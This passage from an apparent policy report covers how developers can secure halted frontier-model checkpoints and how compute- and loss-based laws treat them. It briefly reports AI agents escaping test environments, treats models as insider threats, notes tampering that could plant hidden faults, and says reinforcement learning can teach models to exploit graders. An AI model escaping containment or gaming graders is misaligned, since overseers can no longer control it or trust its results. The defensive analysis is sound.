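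Outside estimates put the leading companies well below the top of the scale. Thiergart personally estimated in May 2025 that most were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3. *Closing the AI Security Gap* put them at about SL3 a year later, with some measures from SL4. Anthropic, for instance, allowed only approved programs to run and limited the flow of data out of its systems, though it enforced that limit in the network, whereas SL4 requires enforcement in hardware. Neither estimate is based on an independent inspection. If they are roughly right, no leading company could count on stopping a capable state that targeted it.

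### Leaks and intrusions

RAND counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which someone irreversibly leaked one of the most capable models of its time. It cites news reports about a Meta model in March 2023 and a model from the French company Mistral in January 2024.

In other publicly reported incidents, outsiders obtained information, code or the use of a model. *Closing the AI Security Gap* lists four:

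- In 2023, a hacker reportedly got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and obtained private information about its technology.
- In March 2026, a wrongly configured publishing system at Anthropic revealed information about Mythos Preview, a model the company had not yet announced.
- Later that month, Anthropic mistakenly exposed the source code of Claude Code, its programming tool.
- In April 2026, an unauthorised group reached Mythos Preview itself through access that Anthropic had given to a contractor. This happened on the day Anthropic began a limited release of the model.

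The article reports no theft of weights in any of these cases. People who can only send requests to a model can misuse it until the company cuts them off, but they cannot retrain it as they could with a copy of the weights. Other stolen information can still help someone finish training a stopped checkpoint, because knowing how a company trains its models reduces the skill needed. As an example of stolen information, Thiergart cites a Google engineer who took more than 500 documents about chip design.

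Containment can also fail from the inside, as it did in OpenAI's incidents of July and September 2026, when AI agents got past the limits of their test environments. An agent with access to the storage system might copy a stored checkpoint, although the checkpoint itself cannot escape while nobody is running it. Thiergart and colleagues therefore count AI models among the insiders that a company must guard against.

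The public record probably leaves out the most serious attacks. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that victims and governments never reveal the vast majority of well-resourced state operations. A company that has announced no theft may also have had one without noticing.

### What a thief would need

A stopped run leaves several things worth protecting, and they differ greatly in size. The table shows the size of one complete checkpoint for a model with a trillion weights, assuming a common training setup. The training calculations use 16-bit numbers, which take 2 bytes each. The training program also keeps a more precise 32-bit copy of every weight, because many of the adjustments are too small to register in 16 bits. Adam, the most widely used family of optimisers, stores two running averages for each weight, one of recent slopes (the direction and size of the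 adjustments that training calls for) and one of their squares.

| What the checkpoint contains | Bytes per weight | Size for a trillion weights |
|---|---|---|
| Weights in 16-bit form | 2 | 2 TB |
| Full-precision copy of the weights | 4 | 4 TB |
| Adam's average of recent slopes | 4 | 4 TB |
| Adam's average of their squares | 4 | 4 TB |
| Total | 14 | 14 TB |

The checkpoint's size helps defenders. At 10 gigabits a second, an ordinary speed for a data centre, 2 TB takes about 27 minutes to transfer. If hardware limits traffic leaving the protected network to 1 megabyte a second, the same file takes 23 days and the complete checkpoint 162 days, which gives the security team time to notice a theft. Some of the experts RAND interviewed called such limits extremely useful, while others thought they would be ineffective and would severely disrupt legitimate work.

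Keeping only the 2 TB of weights and destroying the other 12 TB would do little to stop a thief, because the optimiser state is a short memory that a new run soon rebuilds. At each step, Adam updates its average m with the latest slope g:

m ← β × m + (1 − β) × g.

After k further steps, the old average keeps only βᵏ of its original share. With β = 0.999, a typical value for the slower of the two averages, the share falls to 37% after 1,000 steps and under 1% after 5,000. Someone who starts with empty averages can take small steps at first while the averages build up. People who fine-tune a published model usually do this because most developers publish only the weights.

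The training data, the code and the practice environments for reinforcement learning do more to lower the completion cost. A developer should therefore store the stopped checkpoint separately from the environments, the data for the next stage and the plan for the rest of the run, so that a single intrusion doesn't expose them all. Code and plans are hard to protect, however, because they are small files that many employees need, and RAND considers a model's design harder to keep secret than its weights.

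### How many copies there are

A long training run can produce hundreds of checkpoint files. Suppose the trillion-weight model uses 100 billion weights for each token, which keeps pretraining at the earlier illustrative price of $10 million. The developer plans a 60-day run and halts it on day 54. If the training program saves a complete checkpoint every four hours, it will have saved 324 by then, totaling about 4,500 TB. Developers often delete most of these during the run. Keeping only the weights from one checkpoint a day would still leave 54 files totaling 108 TB.

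Testing creates more copies. Fine-tuning eight checkpoints on seven amounts of data, with two samples of each size, produces 112 tuned copies, and one that a tester forgot could be the most dangerous file the developer has. Backups and copies at cloud companies add to the total. Thiergart said in 2025 that researchers sometimes still kept weights on their laptops.

The first job after a halt is therefore to find every copy. RAND's urgent recommendations include moving all copies of the weights to a small number of monitored systems, since a thief needs only the least protected copy. *Closing the AI Security Gap* asks companies to keep an inventory of their internal models, including any that researchers have deliberately trained to be dangerous. For a stopped run, the inventory should list where each copy is, what training it has had and who can open it.

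### Restricting access and isolating the weights

Restricting access is the quickest step. The developer can withdraw most employees' permissions within hours and require two people to approve each use. Some of RAND's experts insisted on limiting access to a few tens of people at most, while others saw no need for such a cut. Access to a halted checkpoint is easier to restrict than access to a model in service, because only the testers and the staff who would resume the training run need it.

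In 2023, Anthropic promised to lock down a model that had passed the next threshold. The company could then delete the weights if its chief executive, its head of information security and others judged the danger great enough. The policy gave no special instructions for storing a model that was only close to the threshold.

The 2025 version set out steps for any model that needed ASL-3 security before Anthropic could provide it. Anthropic could first use an interim measure that gave the same assurance, such as storing the weights in a single-purpose, isolated network. If no interim measure was good enough, it would delete the weights. Anthropic expected this to be rarely necessary. These steps could have covered a stopped checkpoint, because Anthropic treated a model as over the threshold if it could not show that the model was far enough below it.

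Version 3.4 has no lock-down, isolation or deletion step. It still commits Anthropic to maintaining the ASL-3 protections and reporting on the risks of models in use, and it retains the conditional promises to delay development described earlier. Anthropic could still isolate or delete a checkpoint, but the policy no longer requires it to consider either.

Moving the weights to an isolated network allows research to continue. In the draft by Thiergart and colleagues, the weights sit in an enclave, a small part of a larger network that has no connection to the outside world. Staff can test, fine-tune and examine a model there, but only with code that others have checked and signed in advance. They cannot write and run code interactively there, as many researchers prefer to do. Each enclave must also fit inside one building, and anything too large for its outgoing data limit has to leave on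 encrypted disks. According to the draft, this might make it infeasible to train one model across several sites.

A stopped checkpoint suits such an enclave better than a commercial product does, because it has no customers to serve and can stay offline. RAND did not think anyone could protect a model connected to the internet against the most capable attackers. The isolated network can also be fairly small. Holding the 16-bit weights for testing takes at least 25 chips with 80 GB of memory each, and holding everything needed for full fine-tuning takes at least 175.

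The building is harder to prepare because an SL5 site needs shielding against stray radio signals, double sets of locking doors and no windows, and a company cannot make these changes in the weeks after a test triggers. A developer who might have to halt a run should have the isolated network ready before the run begins.

### Keeping the checkpoint offline

A developer who doesn't need the checkpoint for research can encrypt it, copy it to disks and disconnect them. A complete 14 TB checkpoint fits on one large hard drive, so storage costs almost nothing. But someone could carry that drive out of the building, so security depends on the vault where it is kept and on the encryption key. The developer can split the key so that no one person can decrypt the checkpoint.

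Offline storage protects the weights better than a running system can, but no one can work on them while they are stored. The developer must still take the checkpoint out for the periodic retests described earlier, and should run those on an isolated network.

The developer also has to protect the checkpoint from tampering. *Implications of the AI Security Gap* argues that sabotaging a model may be much easier than stealing it, since an isolated network still has to take in large amounts of data. Someone who altered a stored checkpoint could plant a hidden fault in every model later trained from it. The developer can detect such a change by calculating a cryptographic fingerprint of the file when the run stops, storing it elsewhere, and checking that the file still matches it before resuming.

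### What deletion loses and what it leaves behind

Of these options, only deleting the checkpoint removes it as a target. If the developer has encrypted every copy, destroying the keys has the same effect and is more reliable than searching the backups for copies to delete. Outsiders cannot easily confirm that the checkpoint is gone, because they cannot rule out another copy.

If the developer deletes the checkpoint, it cannot resume training, which in the 54-day example wastes $9 million of computing. Deletion also destroys evidence, because nobody can retest the model if someone later asks whether the developer stopped early enough or whether its tests missed something. Stopped checkpoints are rare and useful for research. The comparison proposed earlier between halted, unlearned and filtered models requires one, and a frontier-sized one would be far more informative than the small models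 most researchers can afford.

Deleting only the last checkpoint achieves very little. In the example, the run stopped on day 54 with $1 million of pretraining left. A thief who took the copy from day 53 would have to spend only about $170,000 more than that, or about $1.17 million in total. To force a thief to spend at least $5 million on pretraining, the developer would have to delete every copy made after day 30.

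Even then, the knowledge needed to repeat the run remains. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) point out in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* that this knowledge is spread across source code, documents, messages, experimental systems and people's memories. A short conversation or a glimpse of a screen can be enough to pass some of it on. They recommend dividing the knowledge so that few people have all of it, but expect that protecting it against the most capable states could require isolated buildings and limits on travel and remote work. In its 2023 policy, Anthropic made the milder promise to share training techniques only with employees who needed them.

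Deletion works best against attackers who could finish training a checkpoint but could not train one from scratch. A criminal group with $1 million to spend might be able to afford the last tenth of the run but could not afford all of it. A rival laboratory could repeat the run anyway, so deleting the file delays it by a few weeks and adds some expense. The case for deletion also weakens over time as the price of a full run falls.

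For most stopped checkpoints, a sensible course is to keep one complete checkpoint offline and delete the surplus copies and dangerous tuned versions after testing. Deleting everything makes sense if finishing the training would be cheap, the finished model would be dangerous if many people had it, and the developer cannot provide the security that the finished model would need. The developer should first save the test results and training records, which preserve some of the evidence.

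### What the law requires

*California Senate Bill 53* (2025) places most of its duties on companies that develop very large models and have annual revenue above $500 million. Each must publish a framework that describes, among other things, how it protects "unreleased model weights" from unauthorised changes or transfers by insiders or outsiders. The company must follow the framework and may not make materially false statements about doing so. But the law sets no minimum level of security, so a company could comply with a modest plan.

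It is less clear whether this covers a model still in training. A company counts as a developer once it starts training a model that it intends to make large enough, and the law's definition of catastrophic risk includes risk from storing a model. However, a "frontier model" is one that the developer has trained with more than a fixed amount of computing. If a run stops below that amount, its checkpoint may fall outside the framework, even if it needs little more training.

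The reporting rule is even weaker, because it requires a developer to tell the state within 15 days about unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their theft, only if it leads to death or injury. If a thief copied a stopped checkpoint and spent six months finishing its training, the developer would not have to report the theft under this rule until someone was injured or killed.

European rules cover more of training. The EU's AI Act requires adequate cybersecurity for the most capable general-purpose models and for the buildings and machines that hold them. The safety and security chapter of the 2025 Code of Practice, which companies may sign to show that they comply, applies this duty throughout a model's life, including development, until the developer publishes the weights or securely deletes them. Signatories must also state which attackers they intend to stop, and take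 account of the model's expected capabilities as well as its current ones. This nearly requires developers to protect a checkpoint according to what it could become, though "expected" might cover only the capabilities the developer plans to add, not those a thief could add. The chapter exempts any model that is less capable than one whose weights are already public, since a thief would gain little by stealing it.

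Neither California nor the EU requires companies to be able to withstand an attack by a determined state, and companies have little commercial reason to pay for that protection themselves. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) explains that each extra layer of security costs much more than the last, while most of the benefit goes to the public. It argues that SL5 needs powers and secure sites that only governments have, and suggests that governments share the cost, guarantee purchases from secure companies or build shared facilities. A shared vault for halted checkpoints would be one of the smaller projects, because it would need room for disks and a few hundred chips rather than a whole training cluster.

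## Writing limits on training compute or prediction loss

A developer who stops a run voluntarily can start it again at any time. A law or an agreement between companies can prevent further training of the model only if it still applies when training continues months later, under a different name or at a different company. Laws in California, New York and the European Union measure training by compute. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist proposed limits based on prediction loss.

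An example shows how the compute rules differ. Company A stops pretraining at 9.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, having spent about $165 million at the illustrative price used earlier. Some months later, someone trains the checkpoint for another 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, at a cost of about $10 million. This brings the total to 1.01 × 10²⁶ FLOP, just above California's threshold.

### California's running total

California's SB 53 applies to "frontier models", which are general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. That total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model" (full text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025).

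If Company A finishes its own run, the result is therefore a frontier model, however long the company paused and even if it calls the extra training "fine-tuning" or divides it into ten short runs. Until then, the checkpoint is below the threshold and most of the law doesn't apply to it. The law encourages but doesn't require developers to report serious incidents involving these smaller models.

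The running total works well against a developer who splits training into stages to avoid the threshold, but it does much less about a checkpoint that is close to a dangerous ability. Suppose the missing ability needs only about 10²⁰ FLOP of fine-tuning, roughly as in the earlier example of a $100 fine-tune. That raises the total from 9.5 × 10²⁵ to 9.50001 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is still below the threshold. Extra training equal to 6% of a run would take the total over the threshold only if the run had stopped within about 6% of it.

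The line may also be too high for many of the most capable models. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report, relays a statement by Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, that the company trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with less than 10²⁶ FLOP each, and many with far less. These included models that advanced the frontier. The statement concerned single training runs, so the legal total for a model built on an earlier one could be higher. But if the totals are also below 10²⁶ FLOP, SB 53 does not treat those models as frontier models, and a checkpoint from halfway through training one of them is even further below the line.

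By January 1, 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to change the law's definition. It has to consider whether developers can tell before training whether the law will cover them, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. Those criteria favour compute, which a developer plans in advance, over a test of what the model can do.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 used the same 10²⁶ threshold. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after agreeing with legislators to bring it close to California's law, so Company A should be in much the same position in both states.

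### When another company finishes the run

Suppose that Company A sells the checkpoint to Company B, which does the remaining training. The model's total training compute is probably still 1.01 × 10²⁶, because SB 53 counts "the original training run" without specifying who carried it out.

But the law puts its duties on a "frontier developer", meaning someone who has trained, or started to train, a frontier model and who "has used, or intends to use" enough computing power to meet the same specification. Company B has used 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about a seventeenth of the required amount. Company A used 9.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP and no longer intends to use more. On a literal reading, neither company would then be a frontier developer, even though the law would cover the model as a frontier model.

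A reasonable argument against that reading is that the specification Company B has to meet includes the original run, so Company B may have to count the compute that Company A used. A court that cared about the law's purpose would have good reason to accept this argument, since otherwise any two companies could escape the law by sharing a run. Until a court decides, Company B's lawyers can still plausibly argue for the other reading.

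Even as a frontier developer, Company B would have few duties if its revenue were below $500 million. It would not need a safety framework, but it would have to publish a short report when it released the model, report serious incidents, and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

The sale could also go unnoticed. SB 53 requires a transparency report when a company "deploys" a frontier model, but giving a model to a third party mainly for development or evaluation does not count as deployment. That exemption is sensible for contractors and outside testers, but it would also let a company pass on a checkpoint well above the threshold for someone else to finish, without publishing anything about it.

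### The European Union's lower line

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk, and so needs extra safeguards, once its training has used more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Company A's checkpoint had used more than nine times that much compute when the run stopped. If Company A puts the model on the EU market, the stricter duties therefore apply even though training stopped just short of California's threshold.

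The Act refers to the "cumulative" compute used for training. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) explains that a recital (an explanatory passage at the start of the law) includes everything meant to improve the model before its release, such as pretraining, fine-tuning and generating artificial training data. The paper still finds it unclear whether every small piece of fine-tuning counts. The European Commission can also designate models below the threshold and change the threshold itself, so the Act depends less on one number than SB 53 does.

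A separate test applies when another company modifies a model. Under guidelines the Commission published in July 2025, that company becomes the provider of a new model if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For Company A's checkpoint, a third is about 3.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Company B used 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or 6.3% of the original, so it would not become a provider under this test. The test presupposes that the original model already has a provider in the EU. If Company A had kept the checkpoint to itself until the sale, the ordinary definition of a provider would determine who is responsible.

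The answer changes if Company B cannot find out or estimate how much compute Company A used. For a model with systemic risk, the guidelines then set the threshold at a third of 10²⁵ FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Company B used more than that, so it would become a provider. Company B would therefore have heavier duties for the same training of the same checkpoint if Company A kept its compute figures secret. This gives buyers a reason to demand the figures.

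The one-third test is a poor guide to whether a modification adds a dangerous ability. In the filtering experiments described earlier, teaching a model a missing subject took less than half a per cent of the pretraining compute. The Commission describes the one-third figure as indicative, so the Commission has some room to depart from it.

### Leaving minor fine-tuning out of the count

A rule that counts every later modification creates a lot of paperwork for little benefit. The model-sharing site Hugging Face listed more than 80,000 modified versions of Meta's Llama models at the end of 2024, according to Pistillo and Villalobos. They were writing about a US executive order, since revoked, that set a threshold of 10²⁶ operations without explaining how to treat fine-tuning. They proposed counting fine-tuning only if it used more than 15% of the original training compute, whether in one run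 or several.

They derived the figure from *Chinchilla*, a 2022 study by Google DeepMind of how loss falls as training compute grows. In their version of its formula, loss is proportional to

C^(−0.15),

where C is the training compute. Loss varies by about 1% at random, so they looked for an improvement of 2%, which would be very unlikely to arise by chance. The extra compute needed is

0.98^(−1/0.15) − 1 ≈ 14.4%,

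and they rounded this up to 15%.

Under this rule, the extra 6.3% in the worked case would not count, and Company A's finished model would officially stay at 9.5 × 10²⁵. The formula predicts that the extra training lowers the loss by 0.9%, which is too little to distinguish from chance.

That calculation concerns average loss on general text, but people choose fine-tuning data to change particular abilities. Pistillo and Villalobos argue that fine-tuning rarely gives a model new general capabilities, which is fair for most of those 80,000 Llama variants. They also cite an exception, a method that greatly improved performance on some tasks using 0.1% to 1% of the pretraining compute. Anyone trying to add the dangerous capability to a stopped checkpoint would look for methods like this.

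As a limit on compute alone, the rule is fairly tight. A developer starting just below 10²⁶ could add at most 15% without counting it, ending no higher than 1.15 × 10²⁶. The difficulty would be deciding what counts as fine-tuning. If Company A resumed the original run with the same data, it could hardly call the rest of the run fine-tuning. If it also changed the data, as many developers do late in pretraining, it could plausibly do so.

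California's vetoed SB 1047 had a larger gap. As Pistillo and Villalobos read the final text, it covered fine-tuning only if the starting model had used more than 10²⁶ operations and the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10²⁵. Company A's checkpoint would have started below 10²⁶, so the bill would not have covered it no matter how much fine-tuning followed.

The table gives the smallest amount of extra training on Company A's checkpoint that would trigger each rule.

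| Rule | Extra training needed | Share of the original run |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53, if Company A continues | 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 5.3% |
| EU test for Company B, original compute known | 3.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 33% |
| EU test for Company B, original compute unknown | 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 3.5% |
| Pistillo and Villalobos, fine-tuning only | 1.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 15% |
| SB 1047, final text, fine-tuning only | No amount is enough | – |

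DeepSeek's reinforcement learning run for R1-Zero cost 3.8% as much as pretraining. If compute is proportional to cost, only the EU's fallback figure is low enough to cover an equally large addition to Company A's checkpoint.

### Using the checkpoint to build another model

Company B could also use the checkpoint to train a different model, leaving the checkpoint's own weights unchanged. In distillation, a new model learns from the outputs of an older one. Kickstarting is a related method in which the older model demonstrates the task but the new one can surpass it. Pistillo and Villalobos cite a case in which distilled models matched ordinary ones with 60% less compute, and recommend that regulators account for reductions in compute of up to about tenfold.

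Suppose Company B uses Company A's checkpoint as a teacher and trains its own model with 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. SB 53 counts the compute used to modify a "preceding foundation model", but Company B's model has its own weights and training run, so its total would probably be 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, even if it performed as well as a model trained from scratch with 10²⁶. The EU's count includes the compute the teacher uses to generate training examples, but the recital doesn't clearly add the compute used to train the teacher.

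The version of the RAISE Act that passed in June 2025 covered distilled models that cost more than $5 million in compute, but only if the teacher was a frontier model. A checkpoint stopped at 9.5 × 10²⁵ operations would not have qualified as a teacher.

Company B could also enlarge the checkpoint by adding weights and then continue training it. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that this saves between 20% and 76% of the compute. They found that neither the AI Act nor the executive order addressed cases where both the original and the enlarged model stay below the threshold.

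### Models that "may come close" to a hazardous capability

The first draft of SB 1047, from February 2024, would have exempted a developer from most of the bill's duties only if the developer could reasonably rule out that its model had or "may come close to possessing" a hazardous capability. Such capabilities included helping to make weapons of mass destruction and carrying out very damaging cyberattacks. The developer would have had to leave a reasonable margin for safety and allow for changes made to the model after training.

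That describes a stopped checkpoint almost exactly. A developer who halted a run because further training might make the model dangerously good at hacking could not easily claim that the checkpoint was far from that capability. The exemption would not apply whether the missing step was fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or the end of pretraining, regardless of how much compute that step required.

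But the draft never defined "close". Read strictly, the term covers nearly every capable model, because fine-tuning one to do something dangerous can cost so little. A looser reading would let a developer fine-tune a copy on 100 examples, see no improvement and claim the exemption. As explained earlier, an estimate of how many examples a model needs to learn an ability can be wrong by more than a factor of ten, and a company should not face penalties over a judgement that uncertain.

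A legislature could fix this by defining closeness as the cost of bringing the checkpoint to the capability threshold. For example, the stricter duties could apply if a competent team using public methods could do this within six months for less than $1 million. A regulator could then hire such a team to try. Anthropic's abandoned 1% rule worked in a similar way. The dollar limit would be arbitrary and need regular revision, but it would at least be based on what makes the checkpoint dangerous.

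The bill also had a compute threshold. Pistillo and Villalobos quote a May 2024 version of it that was meant to keep up with better methods. It covered any model that could reasonably be expected to perform as well as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations in 2024. This might have covered efficient models like the Claude models McCandlish described. But Pistillo and Villalobos knew of no model that had crossed 10²⁶ by the end of 2024, so there would have been no clear example to compare with. The final text dropped the comparison.

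When California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed the bill in September 2024, he asked whether regulation should depend on computing costs or on a system's actual risks. The February draft came closer to regulating by risk, which is better for stopped checkpoints, although a compute threshold is still useful for deciding which companies have to do the testing.

### OpenAI's proposal for a limit on loss

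In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published on November 22, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki (2026) argues that companies should use perplexity, or equivalently loss, to compare their models and inform shared safety standards. Developers would agree on "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements", and promise not to cross each limit until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough to meet a concrete milestone. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, notes that Pachocki did not propose a level or start date for the first limit.

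OpenAI published its own losses with the essay, measured on a fixed sample of internal code that it keeps out of training. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. If these are natural logarithms, perplexity fell from 2.7 for GPT-3.5 to 2.1 for that model. OpenAI expects further transformative abilities at losses between 0.70 and 0.68.

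Models may reach that range soon. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's figures for the evaluation group METR. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. At the newer rate, loss would fall from 0.76 to 0.70 in less than five months, compared with nearly three years at the older rate.

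The acceleration could be partly an artefact of the measurement. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) mentions that the philosopher Toby Ord is concerned about the shape of the curve and that OpenAI admits its test sample is small. Between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, OpenAI also changed how it divides text into tokens, which could affect the loss per token if the company did not correct for it. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the blog, doubts that the acceleration is an artefact.

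### How a loss limit treats a run that stops and continues

A limit on loss is easier to apply to stopped runs than a limit on compute, because loss can be measured on the current model, while compute has to be added up from the model's training history. Suppose Company B buys a checkpoint with a loss of 0.77, and a limit applies at 0.75. Company B can measure the loss as it trains and stop at 0.75, regardless of who paid for the first part of the training or whether anybody kept the records. The ambiguity in SB 53 over whose compute counts would not arise.

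A loss limit also accounts for more efficient training methods. If a company finds a way to reach the same loss with a tenth of the compute, it reaches the limit with a tenth of the compute. Mowshowitz quotes a METR employee known online as Tenobrus, speaking personally, who prefers perplexity to compute because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from efficiency.

Measuring loss takes so little time and compute that a developer could do it throughout a run and stop training almost exactly at the limit, instead of waiting weeks for tests of dangerous abilities.

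The rule would have to specify when and how to measure the loss. A cooldown or simply averaging the weights lowers a halted run's loss, so a company could stop at 0.76 and in effect already have a model below the 0.75 limit. The limit should therefore apply to averaged weights or to a copy that has had a cooldown.

A bigger problem is that loss can tell a regulator nothing about a run that continues as reinforcement learning.

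### Anthropic's reply

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, answered Pachocki on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He welcomed Pachocki's essay, published Anthropic's own prediction losses in return and offered to work on shared measures. He calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but sees three drawbacks in using it as a limit.

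A limit on prediction loss misses what happens after pretraining. A table in oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) shows Kaplan's comparison of OpenAI's published losses with scores on Anthropic's internal index of overall capability. OpenAI trained its o1 and o3 models with reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
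| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o1 have the same loss, but their scores differ by 15.5 points. A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which scores 12 points higher. The differences are smaller among Anthropic's models. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet have nearly the same loss but score 130, 133 and 140.

The table can also be used to estimate the fall in loss that would have matched the gain from o1's later training. GPT-4.5's loss is 0.028 lower than GPT-4o's, and it scores 10 points higher. If all 10 points came from better pretraining, o1's 15.5-point gain is equivalent to a fall of about 0.043 in loss. At the rate OpenAI's loss fell between 2022 and early 2026, a fall of that size would have taken about two years. These figures are only rough, because GPT-4.5's later training may also have differed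 from GPT-4o's.

The gap is larger over a longer period. Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI's prediction loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, models released almost three years apart, and concludes that nearly all the company's progress in those years came from post-training. A 2023 agreement among developers to stay near GPT-4's loss would have barely slowed OpenAI until late 2025, but it would slow the company now because pretraining has improved quickly since GPT-5.3.

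A company could also manipulate the measured loss. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese report on the reply, says Kaplan thinks changes to the training method could worsen the loss at almost no cost and without weakening the model. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the extreme example of a model that never writes the letter Z, and so assigns a probability of zero to any token that contains one. The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so a single Z in the test text makes the loss infinite, even though the model might be extremely capable.

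An auditor would spot that trick, but might miss a subtler one or be unable to tell whether an unusual training objective was a trick. Larsen and colleagues suggest that auditors read the training code and data, and also train the model a little to bring out any ability the company has hidden. This extra training is the short fine-tuning test described earlier for stopped checkpoints. If it brings the loss below the limit, the model should count as having crossed the limit.

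For now, each company also measures loss on its own code. According to oaoage, only the slopes of the curves are comparable, so a loss of 0.75 would mean something different at OpenAI and at Anthropic. This seems fixable with a shared test set. Larsen and colleagues think a reasonable third party could fairly easily assemble one for all the leading companies, though the third party would have to keep the text secret so that nobody trained on it.

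### Why a pretraining limit may push effort into reinforcement learning

Kaplan also objects that companies would respond to a limit on pretraining by doing more reinforcement learning. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) quotes Kaplan's warning that this "may be a more dangerous path".

Suppose a company divides 100 units of computing between pretraining and reinforcement learning, 60 to 40, because one more unit would help about equally in either place. If a limit on loss then makes further pretraining useless, the company's best use for many of the 60 units is more reinforcement learning on its last permitted base model. Every company at the limit would therefore have a stopped checkpoint, the computing to train it further, and a strong motive to do so.

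The direct gain might be modest. The formula given earlier adds 6 points for each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute, so going from 40 units to 100 would add only 2.4 points. But the company would move its researchers too, and they might find methods that get more capability from each unit of compute. The formula could not have predicted the jump from GPT-4o to o1, which came from a new way of training.

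Kaplan's concern is about safety as well as capability, because reinforcement learning can teach a model to exploit flaws in its tasks or graders. According to 凤凰网, Anthropic uses thousands of reinforcement learning environments and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents. If a limit on the other route led companies to build such environments faster, more of them would probably be faulty.

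That argument is plausible, but Kaplan works for a company that the limit would constrain, and there is little public evidence on how far companies would shift toward reinforcement learning. They already have a strong incentive to do as much of it as is worthwhile. With a limit on pretraining, they would also lack the stronger base models that Shen and colleagues found make reinforcement learning more effective.

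### What can still be said for the limit

Pachocki had already conceded much of this. Larsen and colleagues list four problems that his essay raises: companies' losses are hard to compare, loss isn't tied to tests that could guide action, it leaves out advances beyond pretraining, and nobody knows how low it can go. Kaplan's comparison of GPT-4o and o1 is a strong argument against a limit based only on loss, but Pachocki's proposal also refers to "other measurements".

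Larsen and colleagues, who write for the AI Futures Project and want a much greater slowdown, would still support the simple version. They consider it incomplete because it omits reinforcement learning, but not harmful. They think it would slow progress somewhat and give companies a working standard that they could add further limits to. It is also harder to manipulate than a promise to write a convincing safety case. They don't expect it to be enough, because existing base models may already be good enough for post-training alone to turn one into a superhuman AI researcher. That researcher could probably go on to build more capable systems despite the limit.

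Larsen and colleagues worry more that companies would keep finding better pretraining methods that the limit stopped them from using in their largest runs. Someone could steal these methods, or a company could apply them all at once when the limit was relaxed or broken. Larsen and colleagues would prefer to restrict research on pretraining methods too, but that would be far harder to enforce because a new method can be a few lines of code. They also argue that a later burst of progress makes a limit harmful only if the burst outweighs the time gained beforehand.

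Alongside loss, Kaplan would measure a model's overall capability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Kaplan's post also raises the idea of placing outside evaluators inside companies, according to The Rupture Brief. These measurements would detect a checkpoint that somebody had finished with reinforcement learning, but only once the training had worked, and with the usual difficulty of getting a model to perform at its best. Loss gives earlier warning of what pretraining makes possible. An agreement about stopped runs needs a loss limit to decide when pretraining stops and capability tests on the resulting model as reinforcement learning proceeds.

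### Limiting post-training separately

Another approach is to set a separate limit on post-training. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that wants governments to halt work towards superhuman AI, proposed this in a draft treaty published in November 2025. The treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and post-training above 10²³ FLOP. The separate limit is needed because many existing models were trained with far more than 10²⁴ FLOP, and a ban on new large runs alone would let their owners keep improving them.

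Under those terms, Company A's checkpoint could receive at most 10²³ FLOP of post-training, about 0.1% of the compute used to train it. That would cost roughly $170,000 at the illustrative price. The R1-Zero run took about 1.5 × 10²³ FLOP if its chips sustained the speed assumed in that price, so the limit would have stopped it about two-thirds of the way through. If the chips ran more slowly, as they often do in reinforcement learning, the whole run might have stayed within the limit.

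The limit would not stop narrow fine-tuning. Teaching the illustrative 100-billion-weight model a missing subject, with as many tokens as the Deep Ignorance models needed, takes about 2 × 10²⁰ FLOP, one five-hundredth of what the limit allows. A limit low enough to stop that would cover jobs costing a few hundred dollars, which thousands of companies and universities run for harmless reasons. Governments would have to control who holds the weights, because completing the model is so cheap.

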